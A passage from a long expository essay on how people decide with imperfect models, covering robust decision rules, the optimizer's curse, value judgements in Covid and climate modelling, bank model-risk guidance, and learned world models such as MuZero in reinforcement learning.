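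The test requires a record, but people most want protection when they have none. A shopkeeper who has just opened cannot use his books to rule out the 60 per cent. His choice of *k* then depends partly on temperament. Because the formula is the same either way, buying the insurance doesn't reveal whether he distrusts the model or believes it and hates losing money.

The shopkeeper may also have more than one model. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) deals with people who have several models, each with a serious rationale, but who are unsure which is best and regard all of them as simplifications. The paper gives axioms that justify a rule covering both kinds of doubt. In a simple version, the shopkeeper would apply the formula to each model and go by the worst answer. Suppose a rival model puts the chance of loss at 2 per cent. With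 *k* = 50, avoiding the risk is worth about 6 to him under that model, so he buys the insurance at 5 after all.

These rules never protect against an event the model treats as impossible, because the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that allows it. If the surge program cannot represent a breach in the sea wall, no *k* will make the officer prepare for one. In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a comment on Watson and Holmes, Robert and Rousseau (2016) question whether KL neighbourhoods are the right way to describe robustness, and doubt that the method extends far beyond choices between two actions. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes a more basic objection. It argues that work on robust decisions starts with a model, often one with strong assumptions, and relaxes those assumptions only modestly, when it would be better to start by listing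 the ways the world might be. I think the objection is fair, but the officer would need some way to make that list, and if she could already write down everything the sea might do, she would need her program much less.

### Letting the stakes choose the range

Frigg and colleagues ended their argument about the fish pond without saying how to make decisions with numbers that are not quite probabilities. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) offers a method for making decisions with several conflicting models. It develops a theory by the philosopher Brian Hill and uses hurricane insurance as its test case. Risk Management Solutions, a leading firm in that business, combines 13 models, some of which contradict each other about why Atlantic storms become more or less frequent.

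Insurers usually work with a weighted average of hurricane models. Roussos and colleagues object that the same average can come from models that nearly agree and from models that are far apart, so it hides how uncertain the science is. The weights are also poorly supported, because they depend on how well each model reproduces past hurricanes. There are at most 120 years of usable records, while British regulators want insurers to become insolvent no more than once in 200 years. Experts also disagree about how to score the models. Some underwriters respond by multiplying the average by a safety factor that they have chosen more or less arbitrarily.

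In the confidence approach, the insurer starts with a precise claim about the probability and surrounds it with wider and wider ranges. She can be more confident in a wider range, because it excludes less. She then considers how much is at stake and how much confidence she requires for stakes of that size. The required confidence determines which range she uses, and she prepares for the worst probability in it.

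Roussos and colleagues work through a policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs her 5 per cent, or $5,000. Her minimum price is that $5,000 plus the expected payout. Ten imaginary models give strike probabilities from 0.0061 to 0.0092. The usual method takes their weighted average, 0.0072, and gives a price of $5,720. An underwriter who doubled the average for safety would charge $6,440. Under the confidence approach, the insurer judges the stakes moderately high and decides she needs medium confidence. The narrowest probability range that meets that level is 0.0068 to 0.0076. She uses the upper end and charges $5,760.

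The approach is sometimes less cautious than using the average. For low stakes, the same insurer would use only the best model's 0.0070 and charge $5,700, which is below the price based on the average. For very high stakes, she would use 0.0091 and charge $5,910. Roussos and colleagues would deny that this counts the stakes twice, even though a larger loss already raises the expected payout. They would say that the size of the loss and the quality of the evidence are separate matters, and that it is reasonable to want better evidence before risking more. For example, a person can sensibly bet £50 on a hunch but refuse to bet her house on it at odds that look just as good.

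The insurer still has to decide where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. In the example, she first puts the eighth model at the edge of the high level, then moves the boundary because the modellers tell her that this model came from another region. That is a sensible use of expert advice, but another insurer might judge differently. If all ten models leave out the same thing, even the widest range will not include its effect.

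### The optimizer's curse

People also use models to choose among many options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a city is considering three designs for a new barrier, all worth exactly 0 compared with the present one. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is usually one that an error has pushed upwards, and on average it is 0.85. If the city chooses that design, it will expect to gain 0.85 on average but will gain nothing.

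The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 standard deviations for thirty options, and the figure for a hundred is about 2.5. An engineer who runs a hundred designs through the surge program is therefore likely to overrate the winner considerably, and software that picks the best-scoring of thousands of plans or answers has the same problem. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. In that case the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

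In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is a problem with the estimate, not the decision. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and whoever chooses it only needs to plan for a lower result than estimated. When some estimates are much more uncertain than others, the choice can go wrong too. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, accurate to within a coin. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by as many as 19, and one of them reads 60. Anyone who goes by the labels will take the box labeled 60 and get 45 coins instead of about 50.

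Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here means a view about how valuable such options tend to be, formed before seeing the estimates. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and the estimate has an error with standard deviation *s*, and both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)) × (estimate − *m*).

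Combining each estimate with a prior pulls it towards the prior mean, and pulls the most uncertain estimates hardest. Suppose barriers of this kind usually save about 8 million euros a year, with a standard deviation of 2 million. The surge program's estimate is 10 million for a conventional design, with an error of 1 million, and 12 million for a novel one, with an error of 4 million. The corrected estimates are 9.6 million and 8.8 million respectively, so the conventional design now looks better.

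The result depends heavily on the prior. If the savings from such barriers had a standard deviation of 8 million instead of 2 million, the corrected figures would be about 10 million and 11.2 million, and the novel design would rank first again. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from. Companies that run many online experiments can estimate it from the results of earlier ones. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for such experiments, because companies tend to launch changes whose effects they have overestimated. A city that builds one barrier in a century has far less data for estimating a prior.

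An analyst can do without a prior by choosing the winner with one part of the data and estimating its value with another, so that the lucky errors that made it win do not also inflate the estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a winner's value and finds that cross-fitting, which splits the data this way and then swaps the parts, does best when the options are similar. Splitting the data helps with chance errors, but it would not help the engineer much with the surge program, because both halves of her simulations would have the same smooth sea floor. She would learn more by testing the winning design in a program with a rough floor, or by building a small version in a tank.

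## Duties of those who build, report and use models

Suppose a forecaster tells the mayor only that the model gives 2.1 metres for tonight's surge. He has not claimed that the sea will rise that high. But he knows that the model runs half a metre too high in north winds, that tonight's wind is from the north, and that the mayor will evacuate a hospital if she hears a figure above 2 metres. If he does not mention the error and a patient dies in the ambulance, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he only reported the model's output, because he could foresee what she would do with the number. People who build and use models have duties of the same kind, and the builders' duties begin long before anyone reports an output.

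### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner held that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The duty officer should act on "the streets will stay dry" only if her credence in it is above 0.95, or above 0.99 once the hospital has moved its patients.

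Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report a probability and leave others to decide whether to accept the hypothesis. This would suit a forecaster who serves both the officer and a container port with a much higher threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.10 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.10. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about one.

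Winsberg, and later Parker and Winsberg together, gave a reply that does not depend on settling this. A model's probability depends on what its builders worked on, which they chose partly by what they cared about. Suppose the programmers have a year to improve the surge program either at the harbour mouth or in the canals, and choose the harbour because the port is paying. The next winter the program gives a canal street a flood probability of 0.02. If they had spent the year on the canals, it might have given 0.06. Nobody considers the consequences of error when reading the 0.02, but the figure still reflects the earlier choice. Jeffrey could ask the forecaster to correct for the neglect of the canals. Parker and Winsberg answer that this is often not feasible, because a large model contains too many such choices for anyone to trace their effects.

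Winsberg and Harvard give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected deaths and hospital demand under several policies. The group needed to know what share of infected people would die at each age. One source was the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which everyone had been tested, but the numbers were small and most of the passengers were old. The other was Hubei province in China, which had plentiful data for every age group, but nobody knew how many people there had been infected. The group chose Hubei and estimated infections there from tests of 689 people flown home from the region, 6 of whom were positive. One more positive test would have lowered every estimated fatality rate by a seventh. The Hubei rates implied that 2.9 per cent of those infected on the ship would die, while the observed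 figure was 1.4 per cent.

Winsberg and Harvard infer that the more someone feared Covid deaths compared with the harms of lockdowns, the more inclined they would be to choose the Hubei data. Values could have settled the choice in this way, but a modeller could also have preferred the Hubei data only because the ship had hardly any middle-aged people aboard. A reader who sees only the projected deaths cannot tell which reason led to the choice.

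Winsberg and Harvard also express such choices as a comparison of expected utilities. Let *U*₁ be the value of overestimating a danger and *U*₂ the value of underestimating it, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the probabilities that two modelling options will overestimate it. The modeller should choose the first option if

*U*₁*P*₁ + *U*₂(1 − *P*₁) > *U*₁*P*₂ + *U*₂(1 − *P*₂),

which simplifies to (*U*₁ − *U*₂)(*P*₁ − *P*₂) > 0. In this simple version, anyone who thinks underestimates are worse should always choose the option more likely to overestimate, however wildly it does so. A sensible modeller would also consider the size of the errors, and would then need a value and a probability for each size. The Imperial College program had 940 inputs. Winsberg and Harvard conclude that modellers can rarely state all the values and probabilities behind their choices, which they call the inarticulability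 thesis.

### Harm without a false conclusion

Harvard and Winsberg coined the term representational risk for the danger that a decision about what to put in a model, or how to represent it, will be inadequate for the model's purpose. This risk arises when someone builds or chooses the model, earlier than inductive risk, which arises when someone draws a conclusion from an output. Representational risk can lead to harm even if every conclusion drawn from the outputs is true.

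Suppose the surge program always predicts the water height at the harbour correctly but has no outputs for the canals, where the poorest residents live. The council uses it to decide where to put new pumps, and puts them all at the harbour. The canal streets still flood, even though the program's outputs were accurate. The program in Report 9 had a similar gap. It represented people's ages and whether they worked or studied, but not their income, race or occupation, so nobody could use it to find out whether closing non-essential businesses would shift infections onto the people who still had to go to work.

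Distinguishing representational risk from inductive risk is useful even if the former is only inductive risk about a model's adequacy. On that view, the council falsely believed that the program's outputs gave it all the information it needed. But comparing each output with the tide gauge would never reveal this mistake, and the programmers could have prevented it years before the council met.

### The thirty-day lockdown

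Winsberg and Harvard's main example of a model used beyond its purpose is the simplest model of an epidemic. It divides the population into a susceptible fraction *S*, an infectious fraction *I* and a removed fraction *R*, who have recovered or died. With β for the rate of infection and γ for the rate of recovery,

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*, d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*, d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*.

The ratio β/γ is *R*₀, the number of people one infected person infects at the start. Infections grow as long as *R*₀ × *S* is above 1. With *R*₀ = 2.5, they begin to fall when *S* reaches 0.4, so the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 per cent. But at that point about 23 per cent of the population is infectious, and they go on to infect others. The final share infected, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − exp(−2.5*z*), which gives about 89 per cent. Epidemiologists call the extra 29 points overshoot.

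On 19 April 2020 the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a slightly more detailed version to argue on Twitter for a short lockdown in countries that could not hold out until a vaccine arrived. He wrote that if 30 days of distancing around the peak cut *R*₀ from 2.5 to 0.3, the total infected would fall from 90 to 70 per cent. In India this would save more than 5 million lives, assuming 2 per cent of infected people die. The arithmetic is right, since 20 per cent of about 1.38 billion people is 276 million, and 2 per cent of that is 5.5 million. But in a New York Times article less than two weeks later, Bergstrom and the biostatistician Natalie Dean used a fatality rate of 0.5 to 1 per cent, which would reduce the lives saved to between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

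Winsberg and Harvard have two main objections. First, the model cannot support such exact figures, because it assumes that everyone mixes equally with everyone else and omits the seasons and whatever else makes respiratory viruses come in waves. If the lockdown reduced infections from 40 to 30 per cent instead, its benefit would halve, and its harms might then outweigh it. Second, even if its figures were right, the model would be inadequate for the decision unless decision-makers cared only about Covid infections, because it has no outputs for hunger, lost schooling or deaths from other causes. They add that readers could see the model as a rhetorical device, with a number so large that nobody would ask for a comparison of harms and benefits.

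They also claim that nothing like the curve in the newspaper article happened anywhere, and that the figures in the Twitter thread turned out to be far from true. The modellers can fairly reply that the projections were conditional on uncontrolled spread, which governments and frightened citizens prevented. According to Fortune (2020), the highest share of people with antibodies in a study of ten US cities was 22.7 per cent, in New York, and the city's chief medical officer thought immunity was very unlikely to explain falling transmission. In the simple model with *R*₀ = 2.5, each infected New Yorker would still have infected about 1.9 others at that level of immunity. Infections fell, so something that the model holds fixed must have changed, probably how often people met. The curve's failure to appear is therefore no evidence against a claim about what would have happened if people had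 carried on as usual.

The article's general warning also holds despite most of the objections. Tom Britton and colleagues calculated in 2020 that differences in age and social activity could lower the threshold from 60 to about 43 per cent. At that threshold and a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, a country of 330 million would still have about 700,000 deaths before infections began to fall.

The same defence does not work for the claim about 30 days. If the figures describe only a country where nobody takes precautions, they are a poor guide to India, where many people would have stayed at home after seeing a fifth of their neighbours fall ill. A government needs to know what a lockdown would add to such precautions, which the model does not estimate. Someone would also have had to recognise the peak as it arrived, because in this model a month of distancing long before the peak only postpones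 the epidemic. Bergstrom himself wrote that the short lockdown was no substitute for aggressive control. So Winsberg and Harvard are right that the exact figures should not have supported a policy, but they are wrong to treat later events as a refutation of those figures.

Some philosophers think a model's effect on behaviour can count in its favour even if its predictions are poor, for example if an alarming projection makes people careful. Winsberg and Harvard reply that changes in behaviour have drawbacks too, and that modellers who choose scenarios for their effect put their own values in place of the public's. A forecaster who reported 0.10 when he believed 0.04, to make sure the gates closed, would be making the officer's decision for her. He would also find it harder to persuade her the next time the danger was real.

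### Users who did not build the model

Bergstrom chose his own model and knew what it left out, but many people who use climate projections download them from a shared archive and know much less about how they were made. According to *Climate Models for Guiding Action* (Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, 2025), research groups built most global climate models to estimate large-scale quantities, such as how much the whole Earth will warm. But the models give values for individual squares on a map, so water managers and health researchers can easily mistake these for knowledge of local conditions.

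Winsberg and colleagues describe a problem they call pseudo-detail, in which modellers distort small features because this improves the large-scale results. Artificial viscosity is one example. Another is that some models place nonexistent wetlands between land and sea because the land and ocean components would otherwise fit together badly. This may do no harm to an estimate of global warming, but it would misinform an engineer who consulted the model about her own harbour.

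Many climate models include the Great Lakes of North America, but Laura Briley and colleagues found in 2021 that only a third of one generation of models included the processes needed to simulate the lakes' temperature and ice, which strongly affect rain and snow nearby. A planner in Michigan who saw the lakes in a model might trust its projections of local snow even if it lacked these processes. Comparing models does not always expose such faults. For the upper Colorado River, one model's projected change in runoff agreed well with the others, but only because large errors in its responses to rain and to temperature cancelled out. A water manager who saw only the final figure would have had no reason to suspect these errors.

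A common remedy is downscaling, in which researchers feed a global model's results into a finer regional model or adjust them using local records. Any errors in the winds and moisture that enter at the regional model's edges carry into its results, and the model adds errors of its own. Adjusting results using local records assumes past relationships will hold in a warmer climate. Winsberg and colleagues therefore doubt that downscaling solves the problem, though they cite a regional study in which researchers first checked whether the models simulated the causes of rainfall on the Great Plains.

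Winsberg and colleagues hold that builders have a duty to state what a model is and is not adequate for before they release it. They compare a builder who doesn't with a cat-sitter who faints at the sight of blood and does not tell clients. Users, and organisations that promote the models' use, have the same duty to avoid harm that they can foresee. Because nobody could assess every model for every user, Winsberg and colleagues suggest general guidance sheets like those in consumer magazines. Builders can also list the faults they know about. A warning such as "The coastal wetlands are not real" would help many users whose purposes the builders could not have anticipated.

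Winsberg (2026), in *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, argues that some users have little choice but to rely on weak projections, because research funders increasingly demand local projections that climate science cannot supply. A health researcher may have to estimate wildfire smoke over the next 12 years when no reliable forecast exists, so she cites whatever weak paper she can find. According to Winsberg, this wastes the time of researchers outside climate science and damages trust in science. It can also mislead people about policy, because a health study that takes more smoke for granted suggests that nothing can be done locally, although foresters might reduce the smoke with controlled burns of undergrowth.

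His evidence that funders demand climate projections is weaker than his account of the demand's effects. He writes that some funders reject proposals without them, but none of the eight calls and programmes in his table, as he quotes or summarises them, sets that condition. The US National Institutes of Health "encourages" applications on climate and health, and one Canadian programme asks how to improve public messages about climate hazards. Only the guidance from New Zealand's water and atmospheric institute uses the word "must", and it applies to accounting for possible impacts, which researchers could do without a numerical forecast. Still, applicants compete for money, and a researcher may reasonably fear that a rival who offers a precise projection will look better prepared than one who explains why nobody can make it.

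### Whose needs set the standard

Defenders of the value-free ideal hold that only considerations bearing on truth should count when scientists assess a hypothesis. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, observe that this follows if the only goal of assessment is to find out what is true. People who reject the ideal therefore have to say that assessment has other goals too. Otherwise they would be engaging in wishful thinking by treating usefulness as evidence, as if the damage a flood would do affected how likely it is.

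Lusk and Elliott propose adequacy for purpose as a general framework for such assessment. The users' values help determine the purpose, and scientists then ask whether the model meets it. The city might want a program that gives its answer by five o'clock, misses no more than one flood in twenty and causes at most two needless closures a winter. Those requirements reflect the city's priorities, but whether the program meets them is a question of fact, which someone who disagrees with those priorities can investigate as well as anyone else. Lusk and Elliott hope this framework will partly reconcile the two sides of the debate over values.

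But a model also affects people who do not use it, such as the carpet seller in the lowest street, who never runs the surge program. If the port alone set the standard, a program that missed many floods might count as adequate. Winsberg and Harvard argue that it is not enough for modellers to disclose their values. Citizens who are told only that "we preferred to overestimate deaths" cannot judge whether they would have made the same choices, they argue, because they do not know how much schooling or income the modellers would have given up to prevent one death. Winsberg and Harvard would rather have members of the public help build the models, though they admit it is unclear whether such projects have succeeded so far.

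Residents would probably find it easier to help set the standard than to help write the program. The carpet seller has no opinion about wind drag, but he can say how many needless closures he would accept to avoid one flood. A publicly agreed standard would give the programmers a target and let outsiders check whether they had met it, although values would still be hidden among hundreds of technical choices.

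### "It is only a model"

When a projection fails, its builders sometimes answer that it was only a model. They are often right that they did not claim it was accurate. The answer is also fair when a user ignored a clear warning or treated a projection for one scenario as a forecast of what would happen.

Builders who recommend a policy need reasons to think their model is adequate for choosing between policies. Report 9 made such a recommendation when it concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time", but it gave no analysis of how its results changed with uncertain inputs. Wouter Edeling and colleagues later did this analysis and found that 19 of the 940 inputs mattered most, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in them by up to 300 per cent in its results. Winsberg and Harvard conclude that the report could not have shown much benefit from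 suppression if it had included such an analysis. That conclusion goes too far if it rests only on the finding that more people could die under suppression than the report projected, because even more might have died without suppression. But governments making such a large decision had good reason to want to know how much the projections depended on uncertain inputs, even if the urgency left the modellers no time for a full analysis.

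The answer also fails when the warning was too vague to use. The mayor learns nothing from "All models have limitations", which is true of every surge program. She would know what to change if she were told that this program runs half a metre too high in north winds. But a forecaster who fears blame might add so many warnings that nobody dares act on the forecast, or refuse to give a forecast at all. If the city then floods, his silence has done harm too. He should give the mayor his best figure and the faults that could change her decision.

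### Limits on use in banks

Banks have had to turn such duties into routines, because they use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. It treated both errors in a model and misuse of a sound model as sources of risk. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by competent people with enough independence and influence to get changes made. If these reviewers found serious faults, the bank was to restrict or stop its use of the model until the faults were fixed.

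On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with a new version, SR 26-2, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text describes models as simplified representations whose assumptions make them useful but can also create risk. It therefore assumes that banks rely on models they know to be inexact, and focuses on how banks control them. The topics in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) include testing models, monitoring their results, and setting clear roles and responsibilities. It adds that practices that suit one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose. The consultancy iason's summary, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says banks remain accountable for checking models from outside suppliers, even when they cannot see everything about how these work.

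Suppose a bank uses a model to predict how many borrowers will default. Reviewers compare its predictions with what happened and find that it did well for salaried borrowers, but predicted that 2 per cent of self-employed borrowers would default when 5 per cent did. The bank can keep using the model for salaried borrowers, stop using it for the self-employed and set a date to check it again. The builders could not usefully object that it was only a model, since the arrangement already assumes this.

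The arrangement has weaknesses as a template. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and the OCC says it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains, when poor control of models contributes to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, although the supervisors planned to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance is also meant mainly to keep the bank safe. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of good borrowers may cost the bank little, and those borrowers take no part in reviewing it.

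The city could still borrow the routine for its barrier. It could record that the surge program is for winter storms and that the officer should add a margin when the wind is from the north. Someone outside the programming team, with the power to suspend the program's use, could retest it whenever the weather service changes its wind forecasts. The city would also have to give people in the canal streets a way to report flooding when the program had predicted none, which the banks' guidance does not provide.

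## Outputs of learned world models

The officer's decision doesn't affect the sea level that the surge program predicts outside the harbour, but other predictions depend on what people do. While the barrier is closed, rain and river water collect in the city's canals, and someone has to decide how long to run the pumps. Suppose programmers train a network on years of records to predict how the water level in the canals will change if no pumps, one pump or three pumps start. This network is a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions.

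*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Such models, like the neural network for surges, have few explicit assumptions to examine. Another weakness is that the records they learn from contain nothing about actions that no one has tried.

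### Planning with predicted consequences

World models come mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called an agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a certain water level with two pumps running. It takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount *g* between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1.

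An agent can calculate values with the Bellman update, which works out what a state is worth from what the next states are worth:

new value = expected reward now + *g* × average value of the next state.

If the agent repeats this for every state, its estimates approach the policy's true value function, whatever their initial values. The calculation requires the probability of each next state, which a world model can supply without anyone operating a pump.

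He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, distinguish two uses of a learned world model. An agent can plan each decision by simulating several courses of action and taking the first step of the best one. It can also learn from simulated experience. Dyna learns from both real and simulated experience, treating the simulated experience as if it were real, while the Dreamer programs learn their policies from simulated experience alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the idea to language with a model that simulates the environments in which language-model agents work.

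### A false model with the right values

In most of the examples so far, people hoped that a false assumption would do little harm. In reinforcement learning, a model can be badly wrong about what will happen without causing harm.

Suppose the city has an old pump. If the agent starts it, the pump either runs all night and leaves the canal low, a state worth 10, or fails at once and leaves the canal full, a state worth 0. Each has a probability of one half. The world model predicts that the canal will always end up half full, a state worth 5. This never happens. But if starting the pump costs 1 and *g* is 0.9, the true update is

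−1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.5,

and the model's update is −1 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 3.5. An agent that compares actions by their average value will make the same choice with the false model as with the true one.

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign numbers to states, if both models produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. They argue that a model with limited capacity should use it for what planning requires. Training the model to match observed state changes as closely as possible can instead produce an inexact model, even when an exactly value-equivalent one was available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the value-equivalence approach as "task-relevant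 misspecification", since the model stays correct about values but may be wrong about observations.

The equivalence depends on the goal. In summer the city might care more about barges, which run aground when the canal is low and cannot pass under the bridges when it is full. If a low canal is now worth 0, a full one 2 and a half-full one 10, the old pump leads to an average of 1, but the model predicts 10. The equivalence also fails for anyone who cares about risk. A hospital beside the canal wants to know how often the canal will fill to the brim, and the model predicts that this will never happen, although it actually happens half the time.

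Adding policies and functions to the test lets fewer false models pass. Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model passes for every policy and every function of the state. In the canal example, if a function gives 1 to "half full" and 0 to everything else, the update depends on the probability of a half-full canal, which is 0 in reality and 1 in the model. Similar functions would expose any other wrong probability. A finite number of policies and functions is enough. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, 4 well-chosen policies and 100 well-chosen functions rule out every false model.

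Most of those functions, however, are not the value function of any policy the agent might follow. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore required only that a model give the right value function for every policy. Such a model can still be false. For example, it might have the street lights on the quay flicker at random if the lights do not affect the rewards. Yet as long as the rewards stay the same, the best policy in the model is also a best policy in the real environment, so the model is sufficient for planning.

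In theory, people can rely fully on an inaccurate model to choose a policy if it gives the right value for every policy that picks a definite action in each state. The guarantee can fail if even one such policy is omitted, because that policy may be the best one. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10⁶⁰, too many to test one at a time. Programmers have to train on the policies they have and hope that the result extends to the others.

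### What MuZero's model can evaluate

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known attempt to plan with a learned model without requiring the model to be accurate. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it without giving it the rules of any game (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and predicts how a move will change that list. Training adjusts the program only to predict the reward, the value and the move that a search would choose, so the hidden state need not match the actual position. MuZero equalled AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Grimm and colleagues later showed that, under mild assumptions, its training limits the error in the values that planning needs.

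Early results differed between games. In Go, MuZero's learned model supported searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training, and did as well as a perfect model would have. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move.

He and colleagues then trained 80 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted with the real ones. The predictions were almost exact for a step or two and got worse with every further step, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents developed later. An early agent that came across one of those policies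 in its simulations might therefore not have recognised it as good.

A learned policy normally guides MuZero's search by suggesting which moves to simulate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, the search failed completely on the spacecraft-landing task and on Breakout, and did much worse on the pole-balancing task than a search with the true rules. With the guidance, the search kept to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. He and colleagues concluded that training a model for value equivalence does not guarantee a value-equivalent model.

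In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns the model's hidden states back into pictures. For Go on a small board, the pictures stayed accurate for several moves but were blurred after 20. The pictures were worse for the Atari games, and in Breakout the ball was missing even before the model had predicted anything. Guei and colleagues found that planning made up for many of these errors, though very large searches could make the program play worse. Someone who relies on such a model therefore has to know how far ahead it is simulating and how unusual the simulated actions are, as well as how often the program wins.

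### How small errors grow

A standard bound shows why distance matters. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's total-variation error is at most *e* at each step. This means that no event's probability at the next step is off by more than *e*. The error in any policy's value is then at most

*g* × *e* / (1 − *g*)².

With *g* = 0.99, a state's value is at most 1/(1 − *g*), or 100. If *e* is 0.001, the model puts at most a thousandth of the probability on the wrong states at each step. Being in the wrong state can change the value by up to 100, so each step adds an error of up to about 0.1. Adding up all future steps, with the discount, multiplies this by 100, so the total error can reach 9.9 out of a possible 100.

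Real errors can come close to this bound. Suppose a pumping station earns 1 for every hour it works, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of breaking down for good. A model that leaves out breakdowns gives the station a value of 100, when its true value is about 91. With *g* = 0.9, the agent gives less weight to later earnings, and the same omission overstates the value by less than 1 per cent.

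The bound describes only the worst case. In the old pump example, the total-variation error is 1, the largest possible, but the error in the value is zero. People who know only that a model predicts the next step well can't tell whether the error in the value is close to the bound or close to zero.

### How planning finds the errors

In the cases so far, the policy was fixed before it was evaluated. A planning agent instead searches for the actions with the highest predicted value, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse.

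World models make the problem worse because an agent can steer towards their errors. Suppose a city has never run its canal pumps in reverse, and the model wrongly predicts that doing so would empty the canal at no cost. A planner that tries thousands of sequences will probably find this plan, and an agent trained for millions of simulated hours may learn to do little else. Carrying out the plan would flood the real canal on the first night. A passive forecast with the same flaw might never cause trouble, because nobody would ask about reversed pumps.

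One remedy is to keep simulations short. The agent can start from a state that actually occurred, simulate five steps, and estimate the final state's value separately. With the numbers above, the simulation then adds an error of at most about 0.5 instead of 9.9. But about 95 per cent of any error in the value estimate carries over into the result (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), so short simulations help only if that estimate is accurate.

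Programmers can also penalise uncertainty. They train several models on the same records and lower a plan's score when the models' estimates of its value differ. Suppose three models give estimates of 58, 60 and 62 for one plan, and 40, 70 and 100 for another. The second has the higher average, 70 against 60. If the programmers subtract half the difference between the highest and lowest estimates from each average, the first plan scores 58 and the second 40, so the agent chooses the first. How much to subtract is a judgement, like the choice of *k* in the robust decision rules. If the records are misleading, all the models may also make the same error.

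Either remedy makes the agent more conservative. MuZero's learned guidance has a similar effect, as He and colleagues point out, because it keeps the search close to what the agent already does. This protects the agent from plans that succeed only in the model, but it also makes real improvements harder to find. If a city wants a better way to run its pumps than anyone has tried, it will have to gradually test some new methods on the actual canals.

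### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model that predicts well enough may have learned how its target works, in which case its users could trust it in new situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained networks of the kind used for language to predict the next turn in a list of directions. One network was trained on the shortest paths between pairs of intersections. Its next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs were the shortest possible.

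Legal turns, however, are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

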